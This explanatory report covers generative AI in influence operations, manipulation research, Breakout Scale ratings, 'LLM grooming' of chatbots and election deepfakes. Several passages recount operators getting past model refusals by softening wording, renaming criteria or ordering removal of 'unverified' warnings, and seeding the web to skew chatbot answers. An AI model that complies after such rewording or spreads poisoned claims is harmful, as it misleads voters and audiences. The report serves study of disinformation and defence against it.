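# Misuse of Generative AI for Manipulation and Misinformation, and the Responsibility of the Companies Behind It

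## What counts as misuse, and who stands between the model and the person harmed?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to instructions. People have used it to write propaganda, create fake photographs and voices, commit fraud and build tools to monitor dissidents. Some of the companies that sell it have also released chatbots that misled or harmed users. How far a company should answer for such harm depends on who wanted it, who could foresee it and who could have stopped it.

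Developers build a generative model by training a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large body of human writing, pictures or recordings. They tune the numbers until the program predicts the material well. Older AI systems mostly sorted inputs into categories or estimated probabilities. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) explains that a generative model captures the structure of its data closely enough to produce new samples that resemble it. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next fragment of text and adding it. This procedure doesn't test whether a sentence is true unless the product adds a search or a checking step.

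Once a model exists, generating another page of text costs almost nothing. A forger no longer needs a translator to write to strangers in their own language, or an actor to imitate a voice. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) one person in rural Bangladesh who ran a script named "fake_news_3.py". Each run asked Claude for 15 headlines, three invented news stories in Bengali and 15 prompts for an image generator. The total came to at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories. To spread them, the operator still needed an audience and accounts that would stay online.

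### False content and hidden campaigns

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. The same story can be disinformation when a propagandist spreads it and only misinformation when a reader who believes it forwards it.

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shift opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The usual definition, from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), requires covert activity but not falsehood. For example, Russian military intelligence leaked real emails after hacking the US Democratic National Committee in 2016. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a more recent case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned accounts that probably originated in China and had generated comments blaming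 data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the comments on X beside links to legitimate news stories. The posts deceived readers about who was speaking, but a fact-checker would have had little to correct, because many real Americans have the same worry about their bills.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Plenty of influence is harmless or good. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI model that offers facts to help a person make a sound healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push the person into a bad decision. Cases between these two are harder to classify.

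King's colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, needed a line they could measure before they tested a model on some 10,000 people. For Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, rational persuasion has open goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person room to reflect. Manipulation deliberately gets round a person's capacity to reason, by playing on mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information. The team then chose eight cues that a grader can look for in a transcript:

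- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert a person's judgment, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that harms them.

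Writing before the chatbot era, the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation differently. In *Online Manipulation*, they argue that it is hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's power to decide. Coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option, and the victim knows it. A manipulator keeps the target unaware, so that the target acts on someone else's reasons while believing the decision is entirely their own. Manipulators commonly exploit weaknesses and target particular people, but manipulation requires only that the influence be intentionally hidden. The content can be true. In one of their examples, friends who know that a martini lover worries about weight secretly agree to share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol. The drinker sees the articles and stays sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though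 the drinker agrees that staying sober was the better choice.

A chatbot that openly belongs to a campaign group might ask a voter to sign a petition and add that anyone who refuses is letting hungry children down. On DeepMind's list this is an appeal to guilt, since the definition covers making people feel that they do wrong by failing to act, whether or not the pressure is concealed. On the hidden-influence account it is not manipulation, because the voter can see who is pressing and how. Susser and colleagues argue that a blatant guilt trip is coercion if the target cannot resist it, and that a target who can resist but gives in has acted for bad reasons. This argument is neat, but elsewhere they explain coercion with threats of dismissal and a gun to the head, and a guilt trip seems an odd addition to those examples.

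In the martini case, by contrast, the friends' accurate articles contain none of the eight cues. Counting cues would not flag them, although the friends' secret purpose also fails DeepMind's requirement that goals be open. Much covert propaganda is similar, with polite and partly true messages from people who do not exist.

The more useful account depends largely on what an observer has access to. Someone reading a transcript can spot a guilt trip, but it takes something like the operator's planning notes to reveal a concealed plan. Even the visible cues can be ambiguous. The automated grader that Akbulut and colleagues built was right on about 95% of clear examples, but it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set with many borderline ones. From here on, manipulation means influence that works by deception or by exploiting emotional or cognitive weaknesses, which covers both the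 open guilt trip and the invented American.

### From developer to audience

Five parties make up the chain from a model to the person it may harm. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it into a product or service. The same company often does both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but a bank that buys access to a model for its help page is only a deployer. The user gives the model instructions. A platform such as X, Facebook or YouTube carries the result, and the audience sees it there, usually without knowing which model produced it.

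A developer decides what goes into training and which requests the model should refuse. If it also runs the service, it can examine prompts and close accounts. Prompts can reveal a lot about an operation. The operators in the data-centre case had ChatGPT polish their internal work reports, including one on how to maintain fake Facebook personas. But the company can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the Bangladeshi operator's output, and its investigators can only suppose that the image prompts went to other companies' models. When an operation uses several services, no single company has the full record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that threat activity seldom stays on one platform and that some operators use several AI models at different stages of the work.

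An account also doesn't reliably identify a person. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 accounts. In a separate case investigated by Anthropic, criminals stole a firm's access keys for an AI service and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, may not require an account at all. Its developer cannot see how people run it on their own machines and cannot recall the copies they have downloaded.

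The deployer knows the setting best. It knows whether its customers are accountants or teenagers, writes the standing instructions that give a chatbot its character, and can usually read the conversations. However, it may have little say over how the underlying model is trained. Only the user knows for certain what the output is for.

Platforms can't see prompts, as developers can, but they can see when accounts were created, which ones act together and how far a post spreads, and they can delete or demote it. X seems to have suspended a batch of the fake accounts in OpenAI's investigation without OpenAI's help. A platform can act against coordinated accounts without knowing whether AI wrote their posts. The audience has the least information, only the content and the name attached to it. Journalists and politicians matter more than others in the audience because when they repeat a planted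 story, they spread it to people who trust them.

The route from model to victim is much shorter when a chatbot harms its own user, because no other person or platform stands between the user and the company's product.

### Three ways the harm comes about

In malicious use, someone uses a general tool to cause harm. The Bangladeshi operator, who wrote of the output that "no one knows the news is fake", is a clear example. Such users also push back against safeguards. An account behind a commercial election-manipulation platform in Malaysia asked Claude for a document, which Claude identified as political defamation and refused to write. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building. The company's role in such cases is supplying the tool and safeguarding it, whether well or badly.

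In harm by design, a company causes the damage through its own design choices, without any outsider misusing the product. This happened before chatbots. Uber showed its drivers "heat maps" that mixed current demand for rides with predicted demand, which Susser and colleagues judge clearly manipulative. A company would be doing something similar, with a more effective tool, if it tuned a companion chatbot to make lonely users feel guilty about logging off.

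Some errors are unintended, as when a shop's AI assistant invents a refund rule and a customer relies on it. Klenk notes that generative models sometimes mislead people without anyone having designed them to. On the hidden-influence account, this cannot be manipulation, because nobody meant to hide anything. It is misinformation, and the question is whether the company took enough care.

A real case can fall into more than one of these situations. If a firm releases an image generator with no block on sexual pictures of real people, and users then make such pictures, the users have acted with malice and the firm has chosen to leave out the block. Klenk observes that it may become unclear how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Theories of shared responsibility are most needed in these mixed cases.

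### Measuring reach and uplift

It is harder to determine what an influence operation achieved than to detect it. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston, Texas, and encouraged one side to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters came, against some 60 counter-protesters, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered the episode a success, but points out that nobody can judge whether it succeeded without knowing what the organisers wanted.

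The Breakout Scale avoids the problem by measuring spread. A message has to reach a community before it can change minds there, and outsiders can observe how it spreads. An investigator looks for the place where the operator planted the content, then for each "breakout", when the message reaches people beyond that place. The six categories are listed below, with examples from Nimmo.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
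|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no spread beyond the community where it began | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within a couple of hours |
| Two | New communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread on any | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter whose accounts reacted only to one another |
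| Three | New communities on several platforms, but not the mainstream media | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press reported on it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Tweets from two Internet Research Agency accounts in a *Los Angeles Times* article in 2017 |
| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | The actor Woody Harrelson sharing a false claim about 5G and COVID-19 |
| Six | A change of policy or other concrete action follows, or the operation calls for violence | The 2016 Democratic email leak, after which the party's chair resigned |

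A rating describes an operation at one moment, and it can later fall as well as rise. A high rating doesn't prove that the operation changed anyone's mind. Hostile coverage counts as spread because it also introduces the message to new people. The Houston rallies reach Category Six because of the call to bring guns, regardless of how few people came. Nimmo wanted investigators to treat such a call as an emergency first and downgrade it later.

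AI companies now apply the scale somewhat loosely to their own cases. Anthropic put the Malaysian platform, with its roughly one thousand fake accounts, in Category Two, which fits. It put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but its investigators found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's wording, that looks like Category Two, unless some of those accounts belonged to outsiders who had reposted the videos. OpenAI chose Category One, which means a single platform, for activity it describes elsewhere in the same document as spread across several. A one-category difference between two companies' reports should therefore carry little weight.

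*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up a concern that Anthropic raised in 2025 that some operators want to build relationships and settle into a community, and don't need a large audience. The scale was also not built for this kind of operation, so a fake persona that patiently befriends forty activists would score at the bottom however much it achieved.

Reach also doesn't measure what the AI contributed. That contribution is called uplift, meaning how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Anthropic looks for uplift in speed, scale and depth, but its definition doesn't separate greater capability from greater harm, and one can occur without the other. The Bangladeshi operator produced hundreds of stories alone, but no one could find an audience for them. The 2016 email leak reached the top of the scale without generative AI.

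Uplift is hard to establish because it depends on a comparison with what people would have done without the model. Anthropic's investigators concluded that people working for Russian state media had used Claude to produce as much as a whole team of trained editorial staff normally would. They may well be right, but they inferred this from what the accounts produced, and nobody measured the same people working without Claude.

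## How do propagandists use generative models?

Propagandists now use generative models in influence operations to pick targets, invent personas to speak through, write and translate material, publish it, make it look popular and report the results to clients. Most of what outsiders know about this use comes from the companies that own the models. Anthropic described nine operations in September 2026, and OpenAI published at least four reports that year.

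### The stages of an operation

Some operators use generative models to plan their campaigns. Three Iranian state-aligned propaganda bodies used Claude to draft campaign plans, doctrine manuals and timetables for spreading posts, work that Anthropic thinks would otherwise have required a fully staffed office. Another operator, whom Anthropic connects with officials of the United Arab Emirates, used a "doctrine file" to give Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide in hundreds of separate sessions, without having to explain the campaign again each time.

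Refusing to help plan a campaign may not stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The campaign doesn't seem to have achieved much. The investigators found memes that matched the report, and the most popular one on the art-sharing site Pixiv had 108 views.

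To research their audience, the operators of the Malaysian election platform loaded census data and millions of voter records into a system they had built with Claude. They used it to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. A network that Anthropic links to the Iranian exile group MEK collected material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, job, politics and arrest history, a kind of profiling that is hard to distinguish from surveillance.

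The operators also need people to speak for them. The byline of "Dr Manuel Godsin", a commentator on African affairs who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, appeared on 53 articles. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or in Norway's research database, and the photograph beside his name matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The MEK network attempted something harder than a fake byline. It had Claude read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not know that they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

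Writing and translation are the most obvious uses. One operator in Kenya asked Claude for tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator in rural Bangladesh with 29 accounts wanted invented news that was "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to follow. Software then turned the text into audio and video for livestreams, because many of the Awami League supporters it was meant for read poorly.

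The work of four users who supplied Russian state media was more like newspaper sub-editing. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. These ran on Sputnik's Telegram channel and on the news agency RIA Novosti, and other outlets repeated them, so that one claim seemed to have several independent sources. This user also spread invented and defamatory claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. A contractor wrote in Latin American Spanish for Sputnik's service in the region, and an employee of a state broadcaster produced screen captions and voiceover scripts. In one of the Russian cases, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

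Operators make the material look popular by generating comments and posting them from fake accounts. The Malaysian platform had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and someone requested a million for the sitting prime minister. Its accounts also behaved like ordinary ones for a period before joining a campaign.

Propagandists also use generative models for a surprising amount of reporting and administrative work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Russian team working on Latin America appeared to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports to its superiors. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", score articles by local staff, and recommend whom to dismiss.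 When Claude flagged the scoring as political, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

### Influence for hire

Much of this work is commercial. The largest example in Anthropic's collection belonged to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. Within ten weeks in mid-2025, the agency registered the addresses for about 70 fake news sites. It paired them with 70 matching accounts on X and added more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented reporters.

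Claude wrote some of these articles from scratch and produced others by rewriting the work of real journalists. The agency sometimes had it slant the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or add politics to a story that had none. This fits a business with several customers better than a committed propagandist. A cluster of 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo generally took the Congolese government's side, including in its conflict with Rwanda. Anthropic suspects that one or more clients had a stake in that conflict, but it could not identify them and found no sign that a government was directing the work.

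The agency's efficiency also helped expose it, because on 11 September 2025 its supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Few real readers seem to have noticed the network. Anthropic rated it Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the material had not spread beyond the agency's own sites and accounts.

The Malaysian platform was also for sale. Anthropic traced it to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul that advertised a "military-grade" system for political operations and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The Kenyan operator used the same template for political tweets and shop promotions. OpenAI attributes the comments about American data centres to what was probably a private technology company serving Chinese provincial governments.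 A user associated with Rybar, a Russian propaganda brand with 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services and edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Investigators found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so the proposals may have been only sales pitches.

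Hiring a contractor hides the client and lets a politician or a small government buy something they could not build themselves. But contractors have a motive to exaggerate. The Istanbul company's control panels showed figures in the millions for the account of one senior Malaysian official, and Anthropic could not verify them. Government employees face a similar temptation. In its internal reports, the Russian team in Latin America took credit for events it had nothing to do with.

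### Invented journalists and borrowed scholars

That Russian team is one of two groups in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. The other, an Iranian group, mainly created seven fake journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that investigators found nearly 100 articles under the seven names, in roughly a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies.

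One outlet that accepted the articles had almost 2 million followers on Facebook, though far fewer people may have seen them. The total of nearly 100 published articles includes both pitches that editors accepted and posts that no editor reviewed, and getting past an editor is a much greater success. According to NPR, NBC News found that the Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another invented author posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can sign up and the staff do not review posts beforehand.

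A Russian influence operation ran a fake research institute called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operatives hired researchers under the name Mia Clark, paid them and directed their work. OpenAI believes the researchers acted in good faith and did not know whom they were working for. The center published more than 60 articles, much of it apparently original research by its staff. AI contributed little to this part of the operation. A model could have filled the website for almost nothing, but the operators chose to pay people, presumably because real researchers and interviews are more convincing.

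An earlier operation used stolen articles for the same purpose. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts in Israel and listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among them. It also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's site were copied from elsewhere. One paper on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The Russian users had ChatGPT write posts promoting the site and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian, but they didn't use it to write the site itself.

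The institute disputed press coverage of these findings. Brandt notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's statement did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership that the institute still advertised. The institute also listed as affiliates at least three current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them had heard of the institute. OpenAI could not determine how the Russian users were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences.

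### Cheap content, scarce audiences

The size of an account's audience seems to limit these operations more than the quality of the writing does. The clearest evidence comes from the Rybar case, in which a user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets at once and OpenAI later found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets is a small sample, and they weren't identical, but the same model wrote them all from the same instructions, so it is hard to attribute such a large gap to the quality of the writing.

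Ben Nimmo, who created the Breakout Scale and now investigates influence operations for OpenAI, had made the same argument in 2024. AI lets propagandists produce more and translate better, he told reporters in comments carried by LAist, but it does not give them a credible way to put the result in front of people. The cases from 2026 mostly fit this:

| Operation | Route to an audience | Company's rating |
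|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political tweets | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | One (Anthropic) |
| Comments on US data centres | Apparently fake accounts on X | One (OpenAI) |
| French agency's network | Its own fake news sites and X accounts | Two (Anthropic) |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | Two (Anthropic) |
| International Burke Institute | Its own website, social media posts and Telegram channels, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three (OpenAI) |
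| Rybar content | Established Telegram and X accounts, some with very large followings | High Three (OpenAI) |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | African news websites | Low Four (OpenAI) |
| Central African radio operation | An FM station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four (Anthropic) |
| Russian hoax in Peruvian schools | Schools, the Peruvian and Polish press, then a politician | Five (Lautman, reporting OpenAI's rating) |

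The table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale partly guarantees the pattern. Category Four means mainstream media carried the material, so operations that reach the media will always rank above those that do not. Comparing results within a single operation is more informative. One of the Facebook pages that supported the Godsin articles had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, yet the same operator got articles into established newspapers such as South Africa's *Sunday Independent*.

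The Central African operation had its own outlet from the start, Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. Investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner say the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operator supplied the topics and the anti-French talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts and posts that sounded like the work of Central African journalists. The operators also offered places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. The local news outlets that also carried the material better justify the Category Four rating, because broadcasting on a station the operation already controls is not a breakout in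 Nimmo's sense.

The Russian state-media desks had the same advantage on a larger scale. Anthropic gave them no Breakout category, and the term would not suit a broadcaster reaching its usual audience. The published material that investigators could match to Claude's text ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that went out on air.

The hoax in Peru began with emails to schools rather than with a media outlet. Russian operatives posing as the regional education authority told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that at least one school did so. A Polish news site picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera. This was the first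 operation to reach Category Five that OpenAI had reported disrupting. The operatives used ChatGPT for translation, editing and some forged material, but the hoax depended on headteachers obeying an official-looking email, which a fluent Spanish speaker could have written without AI.

However, AI may sometimes help propagandists get their work distributed. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians because it gave them prose that read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A similar Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such prose a few years earlier. An editor at a small website decides partly on whether a pitch sounds professional, and poor English used to keep many propagandists out. Fluent text helps much less on X, where an account with no followers has no audience.

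Ratings of influence operations have risen since companies began to publish them. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* noted that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in the spring of 2024 scored above two. The high scores in 2026 come mainly from placing articles in the press, which propagandists can sometimes pay for, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI propaganda has become more effective. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that translated long articles into Spanish and got them onto Latin American news sites, in some cases as sponsored content.

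### Writing for chatbots

A propaganda website that almost nobody visits might still reach people through chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before they answer and may retrieve pages from such a site. Developers also train models on text collected from the web. Someone who publishes enough propaganda could therefore hope to influence the answers that chatbots give. Critics call this "LLM grooming", where LLM stands for large language model.

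The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites in dozens of languages. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels automatically. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network was publishing at least 3.6 million articles a year. Yet its main English-language site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month, which led researchers to suspect that the articles were intended mainly for software rather than human readers.

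In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Of the 450 responses, about 33% repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no answer. Fifty-six responses linked to the network's pages. In an audit that August covering many kinds of false claims, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated them 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. The August audit does not show that the Pravda network caused the rise.

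Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much lower figures. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. The references appeared mostly in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues call such gaps data voids, and argue that these explain the references better than successful grooming does.

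The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to. Two of NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt push the chatbot towards the falsehood, so its 33% mostly reflects cases where someone leads the model or deliberately misuses it. A user who asks an ordinary question would presumably get the falsehood less often. But 13 prompts is a small test, and the distinction between data voids and manipulation is overstated, because an operator can create a data void by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has mentioned, then fill it by publishing the story on 150 websites. Neither study measured how often real people ask about such stories. Both tested models that companies have since replaced, so the percentages should not be applied to current products.

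### How good is the evidence?

The companies can read an operator's prompts, drafts and internal reports, which other outsiders cannot see. This material is good evidence that an operation existed and of what its staff were trying to do. Nimmo told Axios that his team could not have connected the Chinese operation's tweets to its articles in Latin America without seeing its use of AI.

Outsiders have also confirmed parts of the record. All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip that led to the Central African account. Lautman reports that the same investigators found ChatGPT and Claude subscription invoices connected to a coordinator for Politology, the organisation that inherited much of Wagner's influence work. Meta acted against accounts related to the Burke Institute after reviewing information from OpenAI. Brandt reports that, according to Meta, the operators had tried to place fabricated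 papers by fictitious authors on real academic sites.

The evidence about effects is much weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer observe an operation once it goes live. It could not tell what share of the Russian outlets' output had passed through Claude, or confirm whether speeches the UAE operator ghost-wrote for the UN Human Rights Council reached their audience. Investigators fill such gaps with view counts and the operators' own reports, which are often boastful. None of these company reports measured whether anyone who saw the material changed their mind.

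The cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and it could only choose from those it had caught. Some of the people it caught were careless. The Iranian users hid their location with foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions to Claude. More careful operators, or those who run an open-weight model on their own machines, would not appear among these cases. The programme behind the Chinese campaign against Takaichi had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it used locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI learned about it because one participant wanted help polishing their reports. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common such operations are.

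The companies' own interests may also affect what they publicise. OpenAI devoted its June 2026 report to two Chinese campaigns in the lowest Breakout category. One criticised the data centres that the AI industry depends on, and the other was probably connected to accounts spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked users' data. OpenAI presented both as threats to "democratic AI". It published screenshots and admitted that hardly anyone had engaged with the posts, so there is no particular reason to doubt the basic findings. But OpenAI wants more data centres, which gives it an obvious reason to publicise the foreign origin of some complaints about them.

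Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site that published nearly 100 articles with quotations gathered by reporters who did not exist. The article connects the site to an OpenAI-linked super PAC, a type of American political fund that can raise unlimited money. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI advocacy group Encode, was among those who received an email. His suspicions led a colleague at another organisation to run it through an AI detector. Such detectors make mistakes, and the connection to the fund doesn't show that OpenAI knew about the site. Still, a company's own investigators are poorly placed to investigate a case like this alone.

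Brandt, who used to direct the US government's centre on foreign influence, wants AI companies to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies came to do. That would give journalists and researchers more to follow up. The reports would be more useful if they also included totals, such as how many operations the companies found and how many they left out, so that readers could judge whether nine cases were most of the problem or a small part of it.

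## What have fabricated images, voices and videos done in elections?

Deepfakes are realistic fabricated images, recordings or videos of real people or events. The people behind the best-known early election deepfakes hid their involvement. By the November 2026 US midterms, parties and candidates were openly paying to show AI-made videos of their opponents. Nobody has shown that any of the fakes described here changed an election result, though in most cases nobody could have found out.

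### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Ireland

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, voices like those of Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová discussed how to rig the vote. Both immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. Nobody has publicly identified the forger. The timing made the recording hard to rebut, because Slovak law restricts campaigning and campaign coverage just before a vote. Facebook's rule against manipulated media at the time covered video but not audio.

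Progressive Slovakia lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, by about five percentage points, although exit polls had put it ahead. Some commentators concluded that the recording had swung the election, but the gap between the polls and the result is a polling error, not evidence of the recording's effect. Exit pollsters question people who have already voted, so anyone the recording had won over would have appeared in those polls too. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (de Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) also found the commentators' explanation too simple. It put more weight on Slovak politicians who spread disinformation themselves and on an electorate already receptive to pro-Russian messages.

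In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of residents received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to save their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted he had ordered the calls. He said he wanted to warn people about AI, and the Phillips campaign said it had not known about the calls. A magician in New Orleans had made the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs.

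The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from. Lingo Telecom, the carrier that put the calls onto the network, agreed to pay $1 million. It had given them the highest grade of caller-ID certification, vouching that its customer had the right to use the number, without properly checking. Both penalties rested on caller-ID rules. The commission did not penalise ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate. His defence argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognise it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won easily on write-in votes. Nobody established how many people stayed at home because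 of the calls.

The third case comes from Ireland's presidential election of October 2025. A few days before the vote, a Facebook account posing as the national broadcaster RTÉ posted a fake news bulletin in which the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from the race. The story was plausible because another candidate had withdrawn earlier that month. Connolly denounced the video, Meta removed it, and she won with about 63% of the vote.

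Connolly could disprove the video by continuing to campaign, and RTÉ could confirm that it had broadcast nothing of the kind. Šimečka could not disprove the Slovak recording in these ways because it was presented as a private conversation, and it is very hard to prove that a private conversation never took place.

### The midterms of 2026

The previous section showed that propagandists with cheap content often struggle to get an audience, but American campaigns can reach one by buying airtime. *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026), from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, put spending on AI ads at $137 million by mid-October. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the money paid for 220 ads. They ran in 34 states. In the entire 2024 cycle, the Wesleyan Media Project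 had found less than $50,000 of such spending.

The group published three counts during the campaign:

| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads from the Republican side | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The total is a minimum. *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the researchers looked for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed up news reports and had their own staff watch for AI visuals. They used estimates from the tracking firm AdImpact for what each ad had cost to run. This kind of search misses subtle uses of AI, but the list also includes ads that fooled nobody or were not meant to. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*,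 notes that AI use ranged from a substitute for stock footage of a handshake to the likeness of a candidate. Not all of the 220 ads were deepfakes, and the counts do not show how many were.

The share of ads with a disclosure fell from 48% to 27%, but part of that drop probably comes from better searching, and campaigns may not have become much more secretive. According to *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), the group's own staff had only just begun reviewing ads in May, so the first count relied heavily on disclaimers and press reports. That method finds labelled ads more easily than unlabelled ones. Even 27% may be too high, since unlabelled ads are the easiest to miss.

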